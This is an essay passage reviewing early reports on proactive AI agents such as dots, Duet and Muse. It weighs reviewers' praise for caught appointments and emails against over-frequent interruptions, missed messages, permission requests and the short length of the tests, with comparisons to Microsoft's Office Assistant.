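Most of the early reviews are favourable, and they praise the agents most strongly for catching things people had missed. When Jeremy Caplan was testing 12 agents, a dot found an appointment in a buried email and warned him that it wasn't in his calendar. Another agent, Thine, reminded him about an important message he had forgotten to send. Muse found an email Radochia had overlooked, though he had told it to search his inbox. In The Verge's test, Duet noticed that the reporter's days off would leave him little time to finish an important draft. It suggested updating the notes he shared with his editor and prepared a message explaining the change.

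Ortiz's account is useful because she had been sceptical and had rarely found a good use for an agent. She set up a dot almost by accident, and without further instructions it began sending observations that, she writes, "have honestly amazed me". Rob Hoeijmakers writes in *ChatGPT Dots* (2026) that he read OpenAI's email several times without working out what was new, since he already had AI with access to his documents and calendar. After a few days with a dot, he began to see a difference.

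These people valued a different kind of help from what the paper clip offered. The paper clip commented on the task in front of the user, who usually had more information about it than the software did. A reminder about a forgotten appointment tells the user something they aren't aware of at that moment, and it matters enough to justify a few seconds of attention. Duet's least popular suggestions, by contrast, were about the reporter's own writing, the kind of task the paper clip commented on. This pattern comes from a handful of reviews, but it fits Horvitz's distinction between what a user is doing and what a user needs.

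Reviewers also found that some agents interrupted too early or too often. Duet chased The Verge's reporter about an article that still had to be edited, though it was early and there was no firm deadline. It had missed the implication of an email saying he would send a link once the piece came out. According to ClawBeat's summary, Muse constantly asked WIRED's reviewer for more personal information, although it browsed the web with fewer errors than earlier agents.

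Accounts of permission requests differ. John Voorhees found that his dot asked for access to each new tool only when a task required it, and that the requests "felt natural". He was less happy about having to authorise each additional Mac on the machine itself, which is awkward when working away from home. His review covers only the first few days, when requests are new and the user is curious about what the agent can reach, so it doesn't show how he would feel after two hundred requests.

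Missed messages are the hardest fault for a reviewer to find. The blog post *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience* (claudenews, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning that Duet can miss things that arrive between its checks. If it checked every three hours, an urgent email would wait an hour and a half on average before the agent saw it. Someone who had stopped reading their inbox because Duet was watching it could be worse off than before, but they would discover this only when a colleague complained.

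The praise is similarly incomplete, because reviewers describe the good suggestions without counting the bad ones. Suppose an agent sends ten suggestions a day, and one a week keeps the user from missing an important appointment. Fewer than 2% of its suggestions would be valuable, but a reviewer could still truthfully write that it had caught something they would have missed. Whether people would keep such an agent depends on how easily they can ignore the other 69 suggestions each week.

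The reviewers are also unusual because they write about technology, get a lot of email, and test new products as part of their job. Siegler says that proactive messages from these agents amaze him nearly every day, but he also hears from many people who have no idea what to do with an agent.

Above all, most of these tests lasted a week or less, and the Office Assistant had also done well in short tests. In early December 2026, Muse had been available for less than three months, dots for about two and Duet for six weeks. A few months of rapid adoption and good reviews would be weak evidence of whether people will keep these agents for ten years or turn off their suggestions by next autumn.
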